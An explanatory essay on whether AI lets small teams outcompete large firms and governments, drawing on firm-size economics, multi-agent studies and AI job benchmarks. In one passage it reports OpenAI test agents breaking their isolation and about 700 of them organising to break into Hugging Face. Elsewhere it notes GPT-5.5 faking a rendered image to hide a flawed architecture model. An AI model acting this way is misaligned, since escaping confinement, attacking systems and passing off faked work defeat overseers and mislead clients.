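# Whether AI gives small groups power that large organisations cannot match

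## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The strongest claim about how this will affect power is that a few people with the right AI will do what once took an organisation of thousands, and that firms, armies and governments without the same AI will be unable to keep up, however much money and manpower they have. The usual reply is that a large organisation can outspend, buy or copy a small rival, and that a government can order it to stop.

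Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI, holds a version of the claim. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei told the investor Nikhil Kamath in a February 2026 podcast that there was "a certain randomness" in how a few people come to lead companies that may soon power much of the economy, and that power was concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident." In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he first lists others who matter, including chip makers, rival AI companies and governments, and hopes that the relevant people will not be "one tiny set." He is worried about the heads of a handful of very well-funded companies. This does not support the idea that five people with a software subscription can beat a multinational, and treating these two claims as one causes a good deal of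 confusion.

### Why large organisations have held most of the power

A conventional organisation is a firm, army or state whose capability comes mainly from many people working together. Part of its advantage is that more people can do more work. According to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. One year of work at the Manhattan Project's peak would have taken ten people 13,000 years. A large organisation can also divide work among specialists, and ten people could not have learned all the trades the project needed.

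Large organisations also pool capital. A company collects the savings of many investors and a state collects taxes, so either can pay for factories, ships or laboratories that no single member could afford, and can survive a failure that would ruin a small firm. But as an organisation grows, its people must put more effort into communicating, checking one another and keeping their aims aligned. Economists use these coordination costs to explain why firms stop growing, though for the biggest undertakings the gains from size have outweighed them.

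Political and military power has also needed many people to go along with it. Dean Ball works at OpenAI and wrote the essay *These Parchment Barriers* for a new blog there. He argues that the state's monopoly on force has always consisted of soldiers, police and officials, funded by taxpayers who had to be willing to pay. He cites the philosopher David Hume, who thought rulers had only public opinion to support them.

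Relying on many people has therefore constrained organisations as well as strengthened them. Anyone who needs 130,000 people has to persuade them that the project is good, or at least tolerable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have stayed in line with human interests only because they could not run without human participation. If that is right, replacing staff with AI not only cuts the wage bill but also removes the people who might have refused. Ball expects that states may soon be able to project force without cooperative soldiers and collect revenue from data centres rather than from wages. That is a forecast, and every army in 2026 still runs on people, but it explains why a question about headcount quickly becomes one about government.

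### Capability is one thing, power another

A capability advantage means being able to do something valuable that rivals cannot do, or being able to do something valuable much better or more cheaply than they can. Power is the ability to get one's way despite others' resistance. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use nearly the same definition of power and trace it to the sociologist Max Weber.

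A small group can have a capability advantage over a large organisation without having more power. Suppose four people with an AI system design a cure for a disease that a drug company with 50,000 staff has spent decades trying to cure. They still cannot sell it in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay by Amodei, estimates that getting a drug through that agency or its European counterpart typically takes seven to eight years. The agency could not have designed the drug, but it can refuse approval and enforce that refusal. Meanwhile, the drug company can offer to buy the team out, and after a few years without revenue the team may well accept.

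The largest advantage on this scale is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead, in technology and other things, large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the situation, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Testing an AI system on its own therefore cannot show that its owner has such an advantage, because the advantage depends on the gap between the owner and everyone else at that moment, including how others can respond.

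World domination is also a very high bar. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns as much as a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 per cent. It adds that no existing institution makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized the most powerful government on earth would still have a long way to go. A small group could fall far short of world domination and still take over a market, make a regulator do what it wants or control one country. Evidence that it can take over a market is weak evidence that it can control a country.

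### Three kinds of small group

A small group here means one with far fewer people than the organisations that normally do the work or hold the power in question. The definition covers three very different cases, and an argument that works for one often fails for the others.

The most familiar case is **a team using AI that anyone can buy**. Amodei has predicted that individuals will create billion-dollar companies on their own, and wrote in the 2026 essay that teams of only a few people were already building businesses with hundreds of millions in revenue. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how one motivated person with AI might carry out attacks that used to take teams of experts and significant resources, though destroying something is much easier than running it.

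Such a team cannot stop others from doing the same. Suppose a certain kind of contract review costs every firm $100 to produce, and five people work out how to do it for $20 with a commercial AI system. If they charge $90, they take customers from every other firm and make $70 on each job. Then a second firm buys the same system and charges $60, a third charges $40, and the price falls towards $20. Customers are now far better off, and the original five are just making a living. To keep earning more than that once rivals catch up, they need something that is not for sale, such as private data, a reputation or know-how that rivals have failed to pick up.

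Wide access to AI makes a big staff less of an advantage. 80,000 Hours suggests that if competition among AI companies stays strong, consumers' access to ever better models could even out differences in what people can do. But matching a large firm is a much weaker result than surpassing it. AI systems also cost money to run, so a rich firm can run more of them for longer. According to The Tribune's *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power*, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that larger companies can afford to keep investing in advanced AI, which may make it harder for smaller ones to compete.

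**A company that builds frontier AI** is in a different position. Frontier AI is the most capable AI in existence at a given time, released or not. To make a frontier model, a company runs enormous quantities of data through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network until its output improves. The hardware and the time spent running it are called compute. Amodei, talking to Kamath, compared data, compute and model size to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when one of them runs short. Research staff choose the design and the training methods, and a good idea from them can get more out of the same chips.

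Such a company can keep its best model to itself, so that rivals cannot catch up by buying access to it. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies already use some models they have not released. Stead and Hobbs observe that a company may also sell its AI to everyone and still capture nearly all of the economic gain because of how the market is structured. In the contract-review example, the AI supplier would raise its fee until the $20 job cost $95.

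A company like this is "small" only compared with a great power or the world economy, since it may employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars. It also depends on even larger firms, any of which could refuse to supply it. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

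Another kind of small group is **a few people inside such a company or a government**. They can try to take control of the organisation they are already in, so they do not have to build anything better than what large organisations have. Other people have stood in their way. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could remove them, and that company leaders have depended on boards and executives. AI that did those people's work and obeyed one person would weaken that dependence. A small group that succeeds this way captures the large organisation with its budget and legal authority intact, so the wealth and strength of large organisations offer no reassurance.

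Some forecasters think this is where most of the danger lies. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that probability comes from scenarios involving a head of government, while those with only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. nonplus says the numbers rest on gut estimates, and the ranking is probably more informative than the percentages. Amodei seems to share part of the concern. In a September 2026 television interview, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said that one government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could."

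### The argument, premise by premise

Four things have to be true for the strong claim to hold, and each has an obvious objection.

1. **AI lets a few people do the work of many.** Against this, a large undertaking includes physical work, negotiation, checking and legal responsibility, and whatever AI cannot take over will still need people.
2. **A small group can get ahead.** Against this, frontier AI needs so much compute and data that whoever gets ahead will probably be a rich organisation, or depend on one.
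3. **It can stay ahead although its rivals are richer.** Against this, an incumbent (the large organisation that already holds the market or the position of power) can buy the same AI, hire away the staff, copy the product or acquire the whole company.
4. **The lead turns into power over others.** Against this, a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it, which is the main reason nonplus gives company leaders acting alone such low odds.

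The second premise involves an old disagreement about whether a clever insight can outweigh a large budget. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2008.

All four premises must hold for the same group. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance that all four were true would be 24 per cent. It is also easy to mistake evidence about different groups for evidence about one, for example by supporting the first premise with a start-up, the second with an AI company and the fourth with a president.

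For a team that buys AI, the case is strongest that it can do the work of many people and weakest that it can stay ahead. For a company that builds frontier AI, getting ahead is easy to establish, because some company must be in front. It is less certain how long the lead would last and what the government would do about it. People inside a government already have much of the power, so their case depends almost entirely on the first premise, especially on whether AI can replace the officials and soldiers who might disobey.

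One development could settle both the second and third premises. If AI takes over the research that improves AI, each advance may speed up the next, and the first company to reach that point may pull ahead faster than rivals can catch up by spending more. This is called an intelligence explosion, and 80,000 Hours treats it as a main route to a very large lead. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in the same profile that the process might fizzle out and let laggards catch up, or that competitors might begin explosions of their own. How far behind those competitors start would then matter a great deal, because a delay of a few months, though minor in an ordinary industry, could be decisive.

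## How AI changes the best size of an organisation

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone, if large organisations have such advantages. The prospect of a monopoly should push every firm towards that size. The economist Frank Knight called this prospect "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion" (quoted in Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*).

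Coase explained the size of a firm by comparing the cost of buying work from outsiders with the cost of managing it inside the firm. To buy work, a firm has to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract. Hiring an employee avoids this but gives managers one more person to direct, and coordination becomes more expensive as the firm grows. Two programmers working side by side can both keep a whole product in their heads, but twenty programmers in four groups sit in meetings, misread one another's notes and start to care more about their own group's part than about the product. The firm stops growing when managing one more job would cost more than buying it from an outsider.

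AI may lower both the cost of buying from outside and the cost of managing work in-house. Software that finds suppliers and negotiates with them makes buying from outside cheaper, which favours smaller firms. Larger firms benefit if software can do work in-house with less management than people need. We can't tell from Coase's argument alone which effect will be larger.

"Small" can also mean different things: that a firm has few people, that a market has few firms, or that a firm produces little. None of these implies the others. For example, a company with 3 human staff and 10,000 AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) might supply half the world's accounting software.

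### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, work through a mathematical model of how AI changes the size of firms. They separate two abilities. Competence is skill at the work itself, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is skill at working with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. Their formula is:

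output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y × 1/(1 + m)

Here m is the number of workers, counting people and copies of an AI, L is the firm's competence, y is its workers' average coordination, and e is about 2.718. The term after L is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly while the firm is small and then levels off at about 5.75. The next term is the gain from building on what colleagues have done, and the last is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues. The product of these last two terms shrinks as the firm grows if y is below 1.

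Suppose y is 0.75 and a firm of six grows to twelve. Finer division of the work raises output per worker by 12 per cent, but the coordination terms cut it by 14 per cent, so each of the twelve produces slightly less than each of the six did. With a competence of 1.8, a person working alone produces 3.6 units, a member of a six-person firm 5.0, and a member of a twelve-person firm 4.8. The peak comes where the gain and the loss from one more worker cancel out:

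best size = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

For y = 0.75, that is 1.75 divided by 0.25, which is 7, minus 1.

| Average coordination (y) | Best size | Output per worker at that size, if competence is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |

The formula for the best size does not include competence. If everyone in the six-person firm became twice as competent, the firm would produce twice as much, but its best size would still be six. Better coordination increases the best size much more than it increases productivity, since going from 6 workers to 57 raises output per worker by only about 80 per cent.

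Once y passes 1, a firm has no best size, because each new worker adds more to colleagues' output than those colleagues lose in attention. A bigger firm therefore always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues call such workers supercooperative.

None of these values comes from measuring real firms. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is a little ad hoc, and they chose 1.75 to make the example concrete. If they had chosen 3.5, the six-person firm would have a best size of 13. The threshold would stay at 1, which is a reason to take it more seriously than any particular headcount.

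### Why a team of people can beat a better AI

The example economy has fourteen people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers, with the scores reversed. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 at both skills but 0.97 at coordination, against 0.75 for everyone else. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in coding and writing, which stays close to the lower of the two. A coder alone therefore has a competence of only 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. A firm of six produces 5.0 per person if all six are coders and 13.8 if three are writers, even though no one's skills have changed.

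An AI that scored 3 at both skills would be more competent, working alone, than any of the fourteen people. But ten copies of it would still average 3 at each skill, because copies of one model share the same strengths and weaknesses, while the mixed human team has a competence of 5. Unless the copies coordinated much better than the people, the people would produce more per head. So even if an AI beats every person in a one-on-one test, that is weak evidence that it can replace a department.

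This result depends on weak skills holding the whole firm back and on there being only one kind of AI. If a firm could combine an AI that is excellent at coding with another that is excellent at writing, it would get the same benefit as the human team. If the AI improved to score above 9 at both skills, no combination of these people would be more competent than it, and they would keep their jobs only if they cost less.

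Imas and colleagues calculate what happens to the fourteen people under four kinds of AI. Running one copy of an AI costs 1 unit, and a person who does not work gets 0.25. In one market, any amount sells at a fixed starting price, while in a second, niche market the price falls to zero at 200 units of output. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, here an AI at least as good as the average person at each ability but short of the best human scores.

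| Kind of AI | Score at both skills | Coordination | Best size of an AI-only firm | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | Coordinators employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | no limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 1 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | no limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 |

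All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs in every row, though superintelligent AI cuts their pay by more than 90 per cent. They stay employed because they cost less than a copy of the AI (0.27 compared with 1). If compute were cheaper or people had better alternatives, they could lose their jobs.

Coordinators do surprisingly well at first. They are the worst in the economy at both coding and writing and would earn 0.70 alone, but a firm pays them 2.41 because they make everyone else more productive. With supercompetent AI, they earn more than the specialists because there is now a lot of skilled work to coordinate and the AI is no better at coordinating it, but they lose their value when the AI learns to coordinate.

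### From small firms to giant ones and back

As AI improves, firms in this model can shrink, then suddenly become enormous, then shrink again.

More competent AI causes the early shrinking indirectly. Competence alone doesn't change a firm's best size, but it gives the firm a reason to replace people with AI, which may be worse at coordinating than they were. A firm whose workers average 0.85 on coordination has a best size of about 11. If it replaces people with AI until the average is 0.78, its best size falls to 7. If the AI coordinates better than the people it replaces, the firm grows instead. Imas and colleagues think AI in 2026 is highly competent at many tasks but poor at coordination, which would fit the leaner start-ups that other researchers have found.

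As long as coordination stays below 1, a growing market adds more firms, and their size stays about the same. If the best firm has seven copies of an AI and demand rises tenfold, there will be ten times as many seven-copy firms. A small team that buys AI can do well in such an economy, in the sense that no firm gains by being bigger, but competitors can imitate it as easily as they could imitate the contract reviewers.

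If coordination is above 1, one AI firm produces almost all the output in a large enough market. At 1.05, for example, the formula implies that a firm with a million copies gets about 40 per cent more out of each copy than a firm with a thousand. If both pay the same price for compute, the larger firm's costs per unit are about 30 per cent lower, so it can undercut the smaller one. Splitting the larger firm in two would lose some of that saving.

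The argument for a giant firm depends mainly on three assumptions. Demand must be large enough for the firm to sell what it makes. The price of compute must stay the same however much one firm buys. And coordination must work as well among a million agents as among ten, which is a demanding assumption. Imas and colleagues say that regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity limits and rigid supply contracts would probably stop a real firm from growing this way.

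The giant firm also makes no profit in the model, because an outsider can always offer to replace the whole industry on terms that suit customers and workers better. That assumption is doubtful. If no outsider could get the chips, data or permission to replace the giant, its few owners could charge far more than their costs while controlling a very large organisation of machines.

People can lose their jobs suddenly even if the AI's coordination never reaches 1. Imas and colleagues raise the value of not working from 0.25 to 1 and hold the AI's skills at 4, below the human team's 5. All twelve specialists stay employed as the AI's coordination rises from 0.80 to about 0.85. They then all lose their jobs, because firms of about eleven AI copies have become cheaper than human firms, which close. In another calculation, people and AI work in the same firm, and the AI's coordination is already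 0.96. As its skills improve from 3 to 3.3, the number of specialists falls gradually from 4.6 to zero. Anyone watching employment figures could see this gradual loss coming, but perhaps not the sudden one.

After the jump to giant firms, further improvement can shrink them again because demand is limited. If an AI has a competence of 1.69 and the market will buy 180 units, the formula implies that a single firm needs about 18 copies when coordination is 1.05, but only about 7 when it is 1.60. There is still one firm with the same sales, but it has fewer agents and may have no people. This result assumes that demand does not keep pace. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents could speed up research and create markets for new products, which would give the firm other work for its spare agents.

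### How well AI agents work together now

Whether any of this happens soon depends on how well AI agents coordinate, and most of the evidence suggests they do it poorly. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular systems for running teams of AI agents on more than 200 tasks. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, puts the failure rates at between 41 and 87 per cent. Imas and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of misaligned agents, lost context and poor checking. But Cemri and colleagues also trace failures to the way people designed the systems. They used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which were already old in 2025. A high failure rate also does not show that one agent would have done any better.

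Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving a single agent and a team the same total budget of reasoning steps. On financial analysis, a team with one agent in charge scored 63 per cent and a single agent scored 35, a relative improvement of 81 per cent. The team's agents could look into regulatory filings and news at the same time. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team assigned each of these steps to a different agent and used much of its budget on messages between them.

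Other tasks fell in between. The best teams gained 9 per cent on web research and 6 per cent on office work, and every team did slightly worse at fixing software. Adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that pattern holds, the more competent an AI becomes, the less a team of copies adds at the same cost. However, the newest models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both well behind the best available by late 2026.

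Imas and colleagues also cite a finding by Kim and colleagues that uncoordinated agents amplify errors up to 17.2 times. That figure estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams of agents failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

The closest thing to a measurement of y comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. According to Imas and colleagues, he estimated in September 2026 that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the team would then raise its output by about 40 to 60 per cent, but output would have to more than double to cross the threshold. With those values, the formula gives a best size of two to five agents. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is one of the main reasons to use a team. Ord also suspects that teams will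 become more competitive on very long problems, where a single agent runs out of room to keep all its earlier reasoning in view.

More recent work confirms that agent teams still fail in recognisable ways. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types, and a sample of 50 runs contained all the broader categories. The paper covers only failed runs, so it cannot show whether failures are becoming rarer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that coordination among agents accounted for less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs, and that the rest came from single agents that could work for longer. He added that agents trained as a team easily settle into working separately.

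During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them organised to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown of coordination, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how the test was scored and neglected their assigned tasks. The incident was a failure for OpenAI, but hundreds of agents did organise themselves, so communication may be a smaller obstacle to large teams of agents than getting them to pursue the owner's aims.

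### Merging industries and Hayek's objection

One firm could also spread across many industries without dominating any of them. Hadfield and Koh argue that the usual limits on the size of firms come from human nature. People communicate slowly and most of them would rather not be working, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and developers could design them not to shirk. (Developers also cannot be sure what goals their agents have ended up with, as Hadfield and Koh themselves stress, so this may be optimistic.)

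In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge to pool their capabilities or split to divide them. Keeping very different capabilities in one firm is expensive, so most firms specialise. If AI makes this cheap, and the same capabilities become useful in many markets, the economy can shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones. A haulage company whose AI is good at scheduling lorries might find that the same AI is good at scheduling operating theatres, and buy a chain of hospitals.

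Such a firm could have hundreds of thousands of employees or almost none, since the merger argument concerns the number of firms, not their headcount. Hadfield and Koh also warn that a large firm does not necessarily have market power. A conglomerate with 5 per cent of the sales in each of fifty industries would be huge, but it could not set the price in any of them.

Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for keeping decisions spread out. In a 1945 essay against centrally planned economies, he argued that much useful knowledge is local and fleeting, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty or what a particular customer likes. Nobody can write all of it down and send it to the centre in time, so the people who have it should make the decisions. The same argument applies to any head office.

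In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think AI weakens this argument in two ways. It can turn know-how that used to stay in people's heads into data that a firm can copy and move, and it lets headquarters process far more of that data. They model both effects with a headquarters and a number of local managers. Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, and a café manager working alone can get 20 per cent of the benefit from extra effort that they could get by working with headquarters. If headquarters can keep track of only 10 cafés at a time, central ownership is sure to be better only if running the cafés jointly multiplies the benefit of that effort by more than 12. The multiplier has to exceed 2.4 if headquarters can keep track of 50 cafés, and only 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100.

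The calculation assumes that local knowledge can be passed to headquarters. When it cannot, local ownership works better in the model, because a manager who owns the ovens has a stronger reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. AI trained on common situations also struggles with rare ones, and some decisions must be made before information can reach headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves, though they think local decisions may do better in turbulent periods.

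Retailing partly supports their view. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples, and shop managers carried out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. These examples involve older information technology, and cheap imports and credit may also have helped the big chains, so they are at best suggestive evidence about AI. But the firms that invested most in information technology grew mainly in sales rather than staff, and at Mrs. Fields the number of people making decisions fell even as the number of shops grew.

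Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that if AI makes a head office's expertise easy to copy, local owners can use it too. An independent café could then have demand forecasts as good as a chain's and still know its own customers better. The two researchers nonetheless expect the chain to win where its sites depend heavily on one another, such as when they share suppliers and stock. Where each site can manage more or less alone, AI could make it viable for a small firm to stay independent when it previously had to join a large one.

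## What small teams with AI have achieved so far

Most of the evidence from 2024 to 2026 on whether a few people with AI can do the work of many compares people who have AI with people who don't. These comparisons can show that AI is useful, but showing that large organisations cannot keep up with small teams requires comparing the two when both have AI.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Procter & Gamble usually asks very small teams of technical and commercial staff to come up with new products. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could take a teammate's place. The journal version covers 791 of the company's employees, each of whom spent a day between May and July 2024 on a real problem from their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair with one technical and one commercial member,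 with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Everyone with AI also got an hour of training.

Each person or pair thought of five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Expert judges then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or whether AI had helped.

| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Share in the top 10 per cent |
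|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person, AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations puts the average proposal ahead of about 64 per cent of those from people working alone without AI. Raw marks were just under 10 per cent higher.

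One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. When both had AI, the person working alone scored almost as well as the pair, but not better. A second person raised the score by 0.24 standard deviations without AI and by only 0.02 with it. On average, then, AI made the second person nearly redundant for this task, which supports the premise that it can replace headcount.

Pairs with AI produced more of the very best proposals, though their lead over individuals with AI could be chance (p = 0.06). A pair also uses twice as many people. If two people with AI had worked separately, at least one of them would have reached the top 10 per cent about 14.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as a pair, assuming their chances of success were independent. Someone would still have had to spot the better proposal, and AI did not help with that. Individuals and pairs with AI picked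 the best of their own five ideas about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for pairs without AI.

AI also made up for some missing expertise. Among staff working alone without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. In the model of competence and coordination by Imas and colleagues, a coder without a writer would need this help.

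Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, so the judges may have liked them for their length. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and score among proposals written without AI, which makes this less likely. A more serious limit is that the work ended with a written proposal, so nobody had to make the product, get it into shops or deal with defects found after launch. The people working alone also had an average of about twelve years at Procter & Gamble and used its methods and data, so they were less like an independent start-up than like a few people inside a large organisation who need fewer colleagues.

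The partners were mostly strangers working by video for a day, and a pair that had worked together for years might have gained more from the second member. GPT-4 is also very weak by the standards of late 2026, and most participants had little practice with it. Repeating the study with current AI might well show larger gains, but it is hard to guess whether individuals or pairs would benefit more.

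### Start-ups with very few staff

Running a company takes much more than writing proposals, so the size of new companies is a useful check. Imas and colleagues see leaner start-ups, flatter organisation charts, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers, but no large effect so far on employment or market structure. If small firms were displacing large ones across the economy, the change should appear in market structure.

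Individual success stories are much weaker evidence. WhatsApp had about 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014, years before AI could write useful software. Software has long let a few people serve millions of customers, because each extra copy costs almost nothing. To credit AI with a tiny company's success in 2026, we would need to know how many similar companies would have succeeded without AI.

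We also hear mainly about the teams that succeed. Suppose 1,000 teams of five people start businesses with AI, and ten of them reach $50 million a year in revenue while the rest earn nothing. The ten winners have revenue of $10 million per employee, which is extraordinary, but the average across all 5,000 people who tried is $100,000, which is ordinary. An investor's list of successful companies includes only the winners, so it can make it look as if AI has made small teams far more productive in general, even when starting one is a bad bet.

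Revenue per employee can overstate how much a small team did itself, even when the company has succeeded. A five-person firm might take in $10 million and pay $8 million of it to an AI supplier and a cloud company, whose thousands of employees do part of the work but aren't on the firm's payroll. Nor are the contractors a solo founder pays to do the accounts, design and customer support. Amodei may be right that teams of a few people have built businesses with hundreds of millions in revenue, but we cannot tell from that how many people did the work.

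### How much of a job AI can finish alone

A small team could take on far more work than its members could do themselves if AI could finish whole jobs without help. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI does this. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design, worth $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. Human assessors at the Center for AI Safety compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

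According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the median project on the index took a professional 11.5 hours and the average was 28.9 hours. AI often has more trouble with programming tasks that take people longer, but the article says this pattern did not hold on the index.

In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent by July 2026, and a model announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reached 41.3 per cent in November.

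Better models account for only part of this. In the July round, a second AI agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction. The spending limit was also $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $50 for the other models. These differences make it harder to say which model is best. They matter less to a small team, because it can set up its agents the same way.

Such a change can quickly become important because a higher success rate lowers the cost of each acceptable project. If every attempt costs $150 and 16.1 per cent succeed, each acceptable project costs about $930, more than freelancers charged on average. At 41.3 per cent, the cost falls to about $360. This assumes that Fable 5.2 uses the same budget. The comparison probably favours the AI, since the projects it can complete may be the cheaper ones. It also leaves out the cost of checking which attempts failed.

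Checking and fixing the AI's work could take considerable effort. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI to judge the work, the AI gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human assessors did. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. An assessor had to open the model in the right software to notice. A small team that takes on 100 projects therefore has to check all 100 and repair or redo more than half, which requires people who know architecture, animation and the other fields involved.

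An employer may also have higher standards than a freelance client. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own ranking of general capability.

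The Remote Labor Index compares an AI agent with one freelancer, not with a large organisation. A design agency with 500 employees can buy Fable 5.2 at the same list price as a team of five. Established firms are already buying it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists the trading firm Jump Trading and the hedge fund Balyasny as users.

### AI agents inside the companies that build them

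OpenAI measures how often AI agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, estimates that the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

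The figures vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same research, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Some broader categories may overlap with narrower ones.

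| Kind of task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Uneven success matters because real projects combine different kinds of work. Suppose a project needs an agent to launch a training run, monitor it and then write the code that runs the finished model. If the three outcomes are independent, the agent completes all three unaided only about 7 per cent of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25). A person who steps in at the right moment can rescue many of the other attempts. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, more than half of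 the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over roughly the first half of the year needed at least one human intervention.

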